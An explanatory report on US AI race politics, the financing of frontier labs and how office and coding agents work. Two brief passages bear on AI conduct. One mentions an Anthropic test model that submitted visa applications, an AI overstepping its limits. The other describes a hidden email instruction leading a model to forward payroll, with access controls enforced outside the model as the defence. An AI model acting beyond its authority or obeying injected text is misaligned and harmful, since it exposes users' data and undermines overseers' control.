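DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1's release AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI "czar", said R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order. R1 is very unlikely to have caused a decision made on the day it came out, but it was a convenient justification.

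The next day Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

The White House then asked for advice on a national AI plan and received more than 10,000 comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the race argument, collects similar language from other companies. Google, for example, wrote of a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy.

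The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, and its first line puts the United States in a race for "global dominance in AI". It proposed to:

- remove regulatory barriers and discourage states from regulating AI
- speed up the building of data centres
- buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon
- spread American technology abroad
- deny advanced computing power to foreign adversaries

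The administration has since published a framework for a single national standard on AI, as Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* reports. The last item on the list has fared worst. In April 2025 the administration had blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump in person, and Phenomenal World (2025) credits him with changing the president's mind. Trump allowed the sales in July, the month the plan came out. In December he allowed Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced either.

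### Two ideas of winning

Officials had different ideas of what winning meant, which helps explain the contradiction. Many in the Biden administration wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first. Sacks wants a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", meaning the chips, cloud services and models that AI products depend on. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AI has improved so much since then that "proven wrong" looks premature, but the argument for market share does not depend on AGI being far off.

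Followed consistently, the two ideas lead to opposite policies in several places.

| Question | Reach AGI first | Spread American technology |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as victory? | An American company or the US government has the first AGI | Most of the world uses American chips and models |
| Should Nvidia sell good chips to China? | No, since Chinese laboratories would use them to catch up | Yes, short of the best, since China then has less reason to make its own |
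| Who else should get them? | Allies that enforce the same controls | As many countries as possible |
| Should companies release the weights of strong models? | Rarely, since rivals could use them too | Often, since foreign developers will build on them |

The two camps agree on building data centres and getting the government to use more AI, which is probably why one plan could serve both.

Much of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. If it is two years away, a chip that reaches China this year will still be working then, and there will have been little time to benefit from a larger share of the world market. If AGI is decades away, or never arrives as a single event, the chip will be scrap long before then, but customers and technical standards may last.

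A weakness in the case for selling to China is that dependence on American chips gives Washington power only if China would struggle to replace them. Beijing has a strong reason to build its own whatever Nvidia sells. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who wants tighter controls, points out that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek describe chips as the main limit on their ambitions, a limit that American sales would ease.

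But strict controls can also drive away American suppliers' customers in other countries. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly explained controls have led other countries to try to replace American suppliers with local ones, which gives China an opening. That is a good reason to treat India or Brazil generously, but a much weaker reason to sell to China. A government could refuse to sell to China and still sell freely to nearly everyone else, so the two ideas conflict less outside China than their supporters tend to suggest.

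Washington has not chosen between them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes American factions that are still fighting for control "from decision to decision" and have not settled what "winning" means.

### How companies used the race

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, is the most direct study of the industry's part in this history. It traces the China argument through advertisements, industry papers and testimony, and examines what its proponents wanted from the government. The Transformer article, by one of the co-authors, summarises much of the evidence.

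Companies have used the race with China to argue for very different policies. Palantir and Scale AI wanted more military spending on AI. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, and Nvidia wanted looser ones. OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how companies went from using the race to resist government intervention to using it to ask for government support.

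The best-known case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of powerful models test them for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the veto is poor evidence that the China argument worked, because his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models instead of the most dangerous uses.

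The following year, companies turned their attention to the laws of other states. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a "patchwork" of state laws would help China "surge ahead". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill in July 2025.

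Companies have also put money into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund named Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that it believes would help China gain superiority. Meta started two funds of its own, one for California. Earlier, Altman, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration.

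Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that lobbying on AI had grown by 265% in three years. Software and services companies employed 1,448 AI lobbyists in 2025, about 30% of the total. The rest worked for hospitals, banks, manufacturers and others, and many of them presumably rarely lobbied on China.

Some politicians supported AI companies without needing advertisements to persuade them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, describes "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies serve the country's values simply by building AI. Altman connected lightly regulated AI with small business, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, suggested that the law might protect some uses of AI as free expression.

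This research provides strong evidence that companies widely used the race as an argument, often to their own advantage. It provides weaker evidence of how much the argument changed policy, because the same companies also had money, expertise and friends in government. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and concludes that the story of a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That conclusion also depends on what China is doing, and Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

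### Sincere or convenient

Many advocates of racing would object that this treats a real fear as a marketing trick. The Transformer article accepts that some of them are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also calls Washington's concerns genuine but disputes much of the strategy built on them. Some of the most worried people do not sell AI. Rosen (2026) reports in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opened a hearing in April 2026 by calling chip smuggling "a pervasive threat".

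Motives are hard to observe, but some kinds of evidence would help to separate a sincere fear from a convenient one.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios account in which Biden's senior officials raised ethics and job losses but were "unusually blunt in private" that beating China came first. That is good evidence that they meant it, because someone using China as a pretext should talk about it less in private. Altman's 2017 warning was also private, but he was asking for money at the time.

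Anthropic's support for export controls is weak evidence that it believes China is a threat, because a company loses little by supporting controls on its rivals' chips. In September 2025, though, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, which one of its executives told the Financial Times would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and the fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund suggests he believes his forecast of an AI boom, but it would make money from the boom whether or not China was a threat.

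Export controls and better security at laboratories follow fairly directly from a fear of China. Looser copyright rules might help American models a little, but OpenAI would want them anyway. When a company cites China to justify every policy it requests, observers can learn very little about which of those policies it thinks national security needs.

In 2023 Altman told the Senate that regulation was "essential". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. New evidence about China could justify such a change, but a company that acted on evidence rather than politics should be able to say what it had learned.

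These tests would classify people better than companies, whose staff may well disagree with one another. They also do not show whether the fear is correct. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that China-linked actors had used its models in influence operations about AI in the United States, and *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) presents these operations as a significant force in the fight over data centres. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that fight. The operations could still be real, but that would not show that they changed many minds.

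### The "Super Intelligence Force" and Trump's autumn

Trump's position shifted in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, which he has called "morally binding". Six frontier developers joined, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), and the industry may get to set up its own body for safety and security standards.

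On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Because the White House uses the term for AI in general, this goal fits either idea of winning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three others:

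- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz

The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks also belong to the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The next day, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have.

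The force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from that meeting, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. Members discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and other problems, and the leaders told companies that late reports "will not be tolerated". They already had one case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

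The force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Sacks co-chairs the president's advisory council on science and technology, and Trump appointed Huang and Zuckerberg to it, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*. If the council writes the study, some of the people assessing the risk will also sell the technology.

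In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, the week of a planned meeting with Xi Jinping, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. About two months earlier he had dismissed the danger. He now accepted that someone should manage it, but still preferred to leave most of that work to the companies.

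## How the companies pay for the pursuit of AGI

Washington has left most of the bill to the companies too. Nobody knows what AGI will cost, and customers cannot pay for it until it exists, so the companies finance the attempt one model at a time:

1. Investors put up money, or an older business earns it.
2. The company buys or rents chips and data centres.
3. The computing power trains a better model and runs it for customers.
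4. Customers pay to use the model.
5. That revenue, together with hopes for the next model, brings in a larger sum than before.

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, can pay for much of their work on AGI with profits from advertising, cloud services and software. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business and depend on investors.

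A company can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $3 billion the next year, after running costs. If the company spends $10 billion that year on a successor, it loses $7 billion, although the first model earned three times what it cost to train. Investors may accept the loss if they expect the successor to do as well. If it disappoints, the company will have lost its biggest investment so far and will struggle to pay for another model.

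Parts of the loop have already gone wrong in small ways. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third, although 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to rivals' models becoming more attractive. OpenAI regained ground that quarter, partly through aggressive price cuts, which make it harder to recover the cost of training. CNAS thinks it very uncertain how many customers will settle for cheap models that are merely good enough.

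### Capital expenditure in 2026

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. The four biggest spenders include Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. Fitzgerald has tracked the four companies' spending forecasts for 2026.

| Company | January forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
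| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this has little to do with AI. For example, only about $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to its cloud business. Other estimates are higher because they count more kinds of spending. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) gives an estimate of nearly $800 billion, which includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

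The spending has cut the companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capital expenditure) from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, even though its cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion.

The companies therefore rely more on outside financing, and their capital expenditure no longer shows the full investment in their data centres. Meta is paying for only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that debt structures used in the boom can hide the real risk. The paper behind it, by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, projects total investment of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032,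 according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That would average 3.6% of American GDP a year, a larger share than in the railway or telecoms booms.

The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate, a company has to buy about two and a half times as much computing power each year to keep its share of the new supply. In a November estimate, Epoch put the growth in capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold for the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and expected that pace to slow.

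### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its annualised revenue at the end of September was about $50 billion, more than four times the quarter's revenue because sales were rising. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was roughly the same two months later, though OpenAI says its revenue is "rapidly growing". Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion annualised.

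Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic would count $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so it might record $80. The profit is the same. Accountants say Anthropic acts as a principal and OpenAI, for those sales, as an agent. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that investors and regulators would examine Anthropic's choice.

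Counting partner sales in full can raise a company's reported revenue a lot. In September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. The following month, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion, and sources said the higher figure had counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. By Anthropic's method, the two companies may have about the same revenue.

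Their losses differ much more. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, so it spent $2.09 for every dollar it took in. In the second quarter, it lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, spending $2.51 per dollar. Spending per dollar of revenue fell, but the loss grew because each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra spending. OpenAI will not break even unless that $1.24 falls well below a dollar.

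OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. Some of that spending presumably goes to training models it has yet to sell, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on every answer.

Anthropic spent about $1.03 per dollar of revenue, or 85 cents on its own adjusted basis. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the change to extra computing power that the company rented at short notice.

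Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) says that $94 billion of it was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. Mowshowitz explains that some investors held notes that convert into shares, and Anthropic had to record a loss as those shares became more valuable. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by then and still had $131 billion.

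Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. It has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, which is about a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. A draft prospectus had put its computing commitments at $518 billion, and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not cancel most of them. Anthropic would therefore still owe most of that money if its customers bought less.

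### Four places to find the money

Enterprise, one of the four markets that CNAS identifies, now provides most of OpenAI's revenue, through products such as coding agents and office assistants. Consumers pay for subscriptions or, since February 2026, see advertisements in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts that advertising business at $1 billion a year, a small fraction of OpenAI's costs. Governments buy AI for civilian offices and armed forces.

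The pursuit of AGI can conflict with the need for revenue when a company uses its models internally. A company that thinks a model can speed up its research may prefer to spend scarce computing power on running the model itself rather than rent that power to customers, and then someone other than those customers has to pay the company's costs.

The mix may affect safety as well. CNAS expects businesses and governments to demand safer products because they tend to be more cautious. Consumers often know much less than the seller about a product's dangers, and some of the harm may fall on other people. When a company uses its AI internally, no outside customer is there to demand safety.

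### The revenue needed to pay for one year of building

A data centre built in 2026 can earn money for several years, so it would be misleading to compare its whole cost with one year's revenue. Take $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' combined forecast, and assume that:

- all of it goes on AI data centres
- the data centres last five years and are then worthless
- half of all revenue goes on electricity, staff, research and other costs
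- investors want only their money back

The data centres then cost $146 billion a year, and paying for them takes $292 billion of annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $118 billion.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. The second row of the table applies that split to all four companies and assumes the data centres last 20 years.

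| Assumption | Cost per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts five years | $146 billion | $292 billion |
| Equipment lasts six years, buildings 20 | $92 billion | $184 billion |
| Everything lasts three years, because better chips replace it | $243 billion | $487 billion |
| Everything lasts five years, and investors want a 10% annual return | $193 billion | $385 billion |

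The table covers only one year's spending. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year, by the fifth year they would be paying for five years of purchases at once, at a cost of $730 billion a year. On the original assumptions, they would need revenue of $1.46 trillion a year. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow by about 65% a year to reach $1.46 trillion in five years. Both have grown much faster than that recently, though fast growth gets harder as a company gets bigger. They also don't have to reach that total alone, because the four big spenders sell AI themselves and use the data centres for other work. Google's cloud business has annualised revenue of about $124 billion, and Amazon told investors that its own could reach a trillion dollars in five to ten years. Adding these figures together would count some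 money twice, since the AI companies are among the cloud companies' largest customers.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of those customers are also spending their suppliers' money. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a company that then buys the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the cloud company's services. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of the developer. The developer has a new model, but no outside customer has yet paid either company anything.

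Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing power and resells its models. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April, according to Fortune (2026), and it later invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and Amazon sells Claude to its cloud customers. PitchBook (2026) says Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also its largest business partners by revenue, so if either pulled back, Anthropic would lose both investment and revenue. Google also competes with Anthropic, as does SpaceX through xAI. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic too.

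*Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was still owed $6 billion at the end of it. OpenAI's own revenue over those 12 months was probably around $20 billion, assuming steady growth between the quarters with known figures. If so, OpenAI's revenue could not have covered the $24.1 billion, even if it had no other expenses.

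These deals may be legitimate. The data centres are real, the developers need them, and a supplier that understands the technology may be a sensible investor. Anthropic also has many outside customers. But circular deals make sales look like better evidence of demand than they are. They also spread financial trouble from developers to suppliers. If a developer failed, its supplier would lose both a large customer and the value of its shares in that developer.

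The suppliers don't necessarily get control in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a class of shares with almost no voting rights, held mainly by its business partners.

### Anthropic's share offering and the autumn sell-off

Investors began to doubt the boom in the autumn of 2026. On 22 October the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had its steepest one-day fall since June. On 5 November it fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. According to Reuters, investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

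Two weeks after the fall on 5 November, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. The share price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

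Despite the sell-off, a company with fast-growing revenue could still sell shares. The offering was worth more than the $70 billion that Anthropic has to spend on computing over the next year, but some of the proceeds would go to existing shareholders, who also planned to sell shares.

The new shareholders cannot easily tell Anthropic to stop. Its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

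OpenAI has put off its public offering until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with about 26 times for Anthropic on its first day of trading. Both valuations depend on a great deal of future growth.

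If investors changed their minds, the damage to the wider economy might be modest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the AI build-out has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the rise in share prices, which leads wealthier shareholders to spend more. If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

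Furman warns that this is only one model. Its equations reflect how the economy behaved in past decades, so it may not capture the effects if companies that invest in, supply and buy from one another all get into trouble at once.

### Whether the spending depends on AGI

If AGI is close, ordinary sales forecasts may be far too low. CNAS notes that some leaders of AI companies expect economic growth of 10–20% a year. Furman's figures imply an American GDP of about $34 trillion, so a year of 10% growth would add $3.4 trillion of annual output. If AI companies kept a tenth of that as profit, they would earn $340 billion a year, more than twice the $146 billion annual cost of the data centres built in 2026. Their expected profit would cover that cost if the chance of such a year were 43%. If the growth lasted three years, a 13% chance of it would be enough.

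This argument holds only if AGI arrives while the data centres still work, and the chips of 2026 will be old by 2031. The companies that pay for AGI also have to keep a good share of the gains, which they might not manage if rivals copied it and prices fell. The bills also come before the profits, so expected profits can help Anthropic pay for next year's computing only if somebody is willing to lend against them.

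*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the largest technology companies' spending to infer how large a productivity boom they expect, since they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match it. This inference is reasonable if each company invests only because it expects to profit. But a company may also invest because it fears what will happen if a rival reaches AGI first, in which case its spending implies a larger boom than it expects.

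Evidence from the wider economy does not yet point to a productivity boom. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. That leaves a lot of room for sales to grow, though some of those firms may have tried AI and found little use for it.

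Neither finding means that the data centres will lose money. The effect on GDP is small mostly because of imports, and an imported chip can earn its owner as much as an American one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales are better evidence of whether the spending will pay off, and they suggest that ordinary products could pay for a good part of what companies have already built. They are much weaker evidence that a company that takes in $68 billion a year can meet commitments of $895 billion.

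Anthropic may not think it can separate pursuing AGI from selling AI. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a plan to build AI that improves AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Under that plan, Anthropic needs progress towards AGI to keep its ordinary customers.

CNAS assumes that American companies will be able to build powerful AI within three to five years, but it is unsure whether they will make lasting profits. Over that period, ordinary customers and patient investors will have to pay for the work. If AGI takes longer, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft can cut back and rely on income from their older businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have a much harder time. CNAS also worries that if one AI provider becomes too big to fail, the government would find it harder to impose conditions on it.

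## Selling office assistants and coding agents

Among their ordinary customers, OpenAI and Anthropic depend mostly on businesses. Businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and in April 2026 more than 1,000 customers were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year.

### What turns a model into a product

A model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. Ordinary software around it, which the industry calls a harness, collects the information the model needs, gives it a list of tools, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds back the results. The same model can therefore be used in many products, and a product can change models. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) described a harness that works with any family of models, so that "every model is substitutable".

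An office assistant's harness connects to a company's mail, calendars and documents. It applies the company's existing permissions, so an assistant working for a junior accountant can open only the files that the accountant can open. Administrators can switch features off, limit spending and read a log of what the assistant did.

Microsoft enforces the permissions outside the model, which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls separating "intelligence from authority" in the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Text can mislead a model. It might, for example, obey a hidden instruction in a stranger's email to forward the payroll. If other software controls access, the model cannot fetch a payroll file that its user isn't allowed to see. It could still leak a file that the user is allowed to see, so the finance director's assistant is a bigger risk than the junior accountant's.

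A coding agent gets a copy of a company's code and a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. The model reads and changes files, then runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code works. If a test fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. There is no such test for whether a sales pitch is persuasive, which is probably one reason coding agents became useful before office agents did. Agents now open more than a third of the pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code.

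An agent can repeat this loop for hours, but long tasks get expensive because the model retains nothing between steps, so the harness has to send it the task's history every time. An agent that takes 100 steps, with an average history of 50,000 tokens, reads 5 million tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable model on general sale, so the reading would cost $40. But it charges only 20 cents per million tokens for text that its servers have stored from an earlier step, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. That cuts the reading cost to about $1, plus a charge for storage.

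Some agents can also use programs that have no connection for them by reading screenshots, then clicking and typing. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* calls this the clearest strength of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says finishes desktop tasks in about 47% less time than its predecessor.

### One request, from prompt to document

Suppose a sales manager opens Word and asks Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, for a two-page briefing on a customer named Harlow. Roughly this happens:

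1. The harness adds the manager's identity, the date and a list of tools to the request.
2. A router picks a model. Nine in ten Copilot requests use an automatic mode that balances quality, speed and cost.
3. The model responds with a search for recent mail and documents about Harlow. The harness runs the search and returns only what the manager may open.
4. The emails mention a late payment, so the model calls for the accounts spreadsheet. The harness returns the figures.
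5. The model writes the briefing, and the harness turns it into a Word document with links to the emails and the spreadsheet.
6. The harness logs which files it opened.
7. The manager checks the briefing, corrects it and takes it to the meeting.

The manager's one-sentence request made the model run three times. A request that requires reading 50 documents can easily cost a hundred times as much as one to rewrite a paragraph, and the manager may not notice the difference. The product's value depends largely on the last step, because the company saves nothing if checking the briefing takes as long as writing it would have.

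### How the sellers reach an office

Microsoft and Google sell assistants to companies that already keep their mail and documents with them. Microsoft charges extra for its assistant, Copilot. Google also charged extra for Gemini until January 2025, when it added Gemini to the business plans for Workspace, its office software, and raised their prices by much less than Gemini had cost separately.

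OpenAI had no office software, but millions of people already used ChatGPT at home. Its business plans give their employers control over the accounts and data. Anthropic reached many companies through their programmers, who use its coding agent, Claude Code. It also sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

| Product | Price per user per month | Customers |
|---|---|---|
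| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30 before discounts, or part of a $99 bundle | Over 30 million paid seats (July 2026) |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Included in business plans, such as one at $14 (2025) | Everyone on those plans |
| ChatGPT for business | $25–30 for the standard plan (late 2025) | Over 7 million seats (November 2025) |
| Claude and Claude Code, for large companies | $10 or $20, plus a charge for all use | Over 1,000 customers spending $1 million a year (April 2026) |
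| GitHub Copilot, for programmers | A seat fee plus a charge for extra use | 50 million users, including free ones (July 2026) |

Readers cannot rank the products by these numbers, because they count different things. A paid seat is a licence that an employee may never use. Everyone on Google's plans gets Gemini, including people who have no interest in it.

Microsoft's figures are the most informative. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Copilot grew from 20 million to 30 million paid seats in one quarter, and that many customers get 20–40% off, so they pay $18–24. Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats by October, according to Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*. Microsoft gave no new count for Copilot that month, but 30 million would be about 6% of the total.

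### Paying by the seat and paying by the token

Under seat pricing, a company pays a fixed monthly fee for each employee, so the seller makes money on light users and loses it on heavy ones. Until April 2026, Anthropic sold seats to large companies at $40 and $200 a month. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* explains that those prices worked only if most people used a small fraction of what their subscriptions included. Agents and automated scripts can use far more than a person.

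Anthropic's later token prices show how large the losses could have become. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change is good enough to go into a real software project. An ordinary chat question, with 2,000 tokens going in and 500 coming out, costs 1.8 cents on Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5. Suppose that:

- Anthropic still sold the old seats, with no limit on use
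- running a model costs Anthropic half of what it charges by the token
- a month has 21 working days and 30 nights

| User | Monthly use | Cost to Anthropic | Old fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker who asks 20 questions a day | 420 questions | $4 | $40 | $36 profit |
| Programmer who hands over three tasks a day | 63 tasks | $212 | $200 | $12 loss |
| Script that runs 20 tasks every night | 600 tasks | $2,016 | $200 | $1,816 loss |

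The seller starts losing money on the programmer at the 60th task of the month. Paying for one script takes the profit from about 50 office workers. Everyday coding tasks probably cost less than FrontierCode's, and sellers usually limit how much a flat fee covers. These limits prevent the worst losses but frustrate the most enthusiastic customers.

Anthropic charges $10 or $20 for its new seats, which cover only access, and bills all use by the token. The office worker's employer would now pay about $18 instead of $40, and the programmer's about $443 instead of $200. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reports that customers also have to commit to a monthly amount based on Anthropic's estimate of their use. If its staff lose interest, a customer may have to pay for tokens it doesn't need.

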